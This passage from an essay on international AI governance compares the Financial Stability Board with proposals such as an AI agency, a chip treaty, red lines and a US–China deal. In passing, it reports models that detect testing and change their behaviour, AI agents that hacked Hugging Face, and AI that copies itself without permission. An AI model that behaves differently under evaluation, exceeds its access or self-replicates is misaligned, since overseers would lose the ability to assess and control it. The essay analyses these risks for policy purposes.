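G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board in April 2009, after the banking crisis. Its members, which are finance ministries, central banks and regulators, decide by consensus, and its charter imposes no legal duties on them. It still does more than issue declarations. Every year it publishes a list of the banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. Members also review how well other members have put agreed rules into law.

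The Financial Stability Board shows that states can make specific commitments by consensus and without treaty obligations. It has a permanent staff, a narrow subject and members with authority over banks in their own countries. The G20's work on AI has none of these features.

But the crisis had just cost every major government a great deal of money, so the board's members had already seen the harm. Banks also want access to New York and London, which gives regulators there power over foreign banks. No government expects riskier banks to give it a military advantage. Financial crises recur and regulators learn from each one, while the worst AI accident might leave nobody able to learn from it.

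Even in finance, competition weakens voluntary rules. The United States and the EU have both delayed parts of the latest international standards on bank capital. The EU did so partly because it did not want its banks at a disadvantage to American ones.

### Five designs for stronger coordination

Natorski cites a 2023 survey that counted 47 proposals for international AI institutions. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that António Guterres, speaking at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, urged governments to agree within a year on a framework with independent oversight. He did not say what form the framework should take.

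Belfield suggests that an International AI Agency could grow out of the existing network of government testing institutes. The institutes would begin with joint tests, then develop common safeguards, and eventually audit data centres. Like the IAEA, the agency would also help members gain access to the technology it oversees. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks such an agency is unlikely because the spread of AI is too hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). Belfield would get around this by monitoring chips, which are scarce and bulky, instead of software.

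Rost raises the more serious objection that recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so even full access to a model's weights and training records may not show whether it is safe. Inspectors could still establish how large a training run was, how well a company guards its weights and whether it stopped when it had promised to. These checks do not depend on how the model behaves when tested, but they would not show whether it is dangerous.

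Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", a non-proliferation treaty, would let countries import the most advanced chips only if they followed the agency's safeguards. Critics can object that it would preserve the lead of countries that already have AI industries, and that China, which makes some of its own chips, could refuse to join. Supporters can reply that American export controls already divide the world this way and can change overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers discovered. Under a treaty, a country would at least know what it has to do to buy chips. This may persuade Brazil or Kenya, but China would gain much less from it.

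The agency could certify each country's AI regulator instead of inspecting companies. This would keep foreign inspectors out of the laboratories, which reduces the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. But a government could pass an excellent law and never enforce it. The Financial Action Task Force addresses this in its assessments of money-laundering rules by covering how well the rules work in practice. Countries might also not dare to fail a great power, and the task force's record on this is mixed. It has put South Africa and Türkiye, both G20 members, on its public list of countries needing closer monitoring, but never the United States or China.

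On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN panel, announced a call for governments to agree on red lines for AI, meaning uses and behaviours they would prohibit. More than 200 politicians, scientists and other public figures signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. They asked for an agreement by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement and an independent body to carry it out. They suggested possible prohibitions, such as AI that designs biological weapons, impersonates people or copies itself without permission, but left the choice to governments. With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached an agreement.

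It makes sense for red lines to start with a few acts that almost everyone condemns, but some of the worst outcomes are not ones anybody would choose. OpenAI did not want its agents to hack Hugging Face, so a ban on hacking by AI agents would have prohibited something the company was already trying to avoid. A better red line would apply to an earlier decision that people control, such as running a model on an internet-connected computer after it has shown that it can copy itself. Governments would then have to agree on a test, which would bring back much of the technical argument that red lines were supposed to avoid.

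The United States and China could make a deal first and let other states join later. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, says the main obstacle is that China will not agree to slow down if that leaves it permanently in second place. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946 partly for this reason. Salib thinks the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress unless it accepts a mutual deal. The threat might work, but it might also convince Beijing that safety is a pretext for holding China back.

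Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, prefers shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so that each side restrains itself only if it is confident enough that the other is restrained too. Countries outside such a deal would still have to live with rules they didn't write. The nuclear precedent gives them some hope, because countries without nuclear weapons got the promises on peaceful technology and disarmament into the Non-Proliferation Treaty before they joined.

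### The case for keeping cooperation voluntary

Many people who oppose binding global rules take the dangers seriously. Their best argument is that nobody yet knows which safety measures work on the most capable models, and a treaty is hard to correct. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still defines a nuclear power as a country that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. If governments had agreed on an AI treaty in 2023, they would probably have based it on the amount of computing power used in training, which is now a poor measure of danger. The voluntary network of testing institutes, by contrast, can change its methods at its next meeting.

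Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify. If a rule holds up a model that would have helped find a treatment, the patients who needed it will never know. After the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a pause by the United States alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies" and help China, as quoted by Roussel and colleagues.

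Rules can protect the large companies they are meant to restrain, because those companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than start-ups can. Belfield argues that a high computing threshold would affect only a few very large companies. But he also explores combining frontier training in a single project run by the United States, its allies and industry, which would leave little room for a new competitor. Baker and colleagues favour verification but warn that, without restraints, verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power.

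States have alternatives to both binding rules and doing nothing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make itself more resilient to AI-enabled attacks without trying to win the AI race or slow it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that an agreement might be unnecessary if the United States kept its lead through strong export controls and very good protection of model weights. That would do little to reassure other countries, and the leading American laboratory could still lose control of its model.

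The argument that too little is known about AI to regulate it is persuasive against detailed technical rules, but uncertainty is also a reason not to wait, because nobody knows how much time there is to act. A loss of control over AI may be impossible to reverse, unlike a bad law, which governments can repeal. Voluntary cooperation also tends to fail when it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic's promise to pause did, whereas a binding rule would hold competitors to the same limits.

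A treaty can be temporary and simple. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely only in 1995. Governments could begin with a short agreement to report serious accidents and near misses, which Guterres also asked for in Barbados. They could do so without knowing how to build a safe model, and a start-up with no accidents would have nothing to report. The Trump administration accepted part of the idea when it agreed to the incident channel with China.
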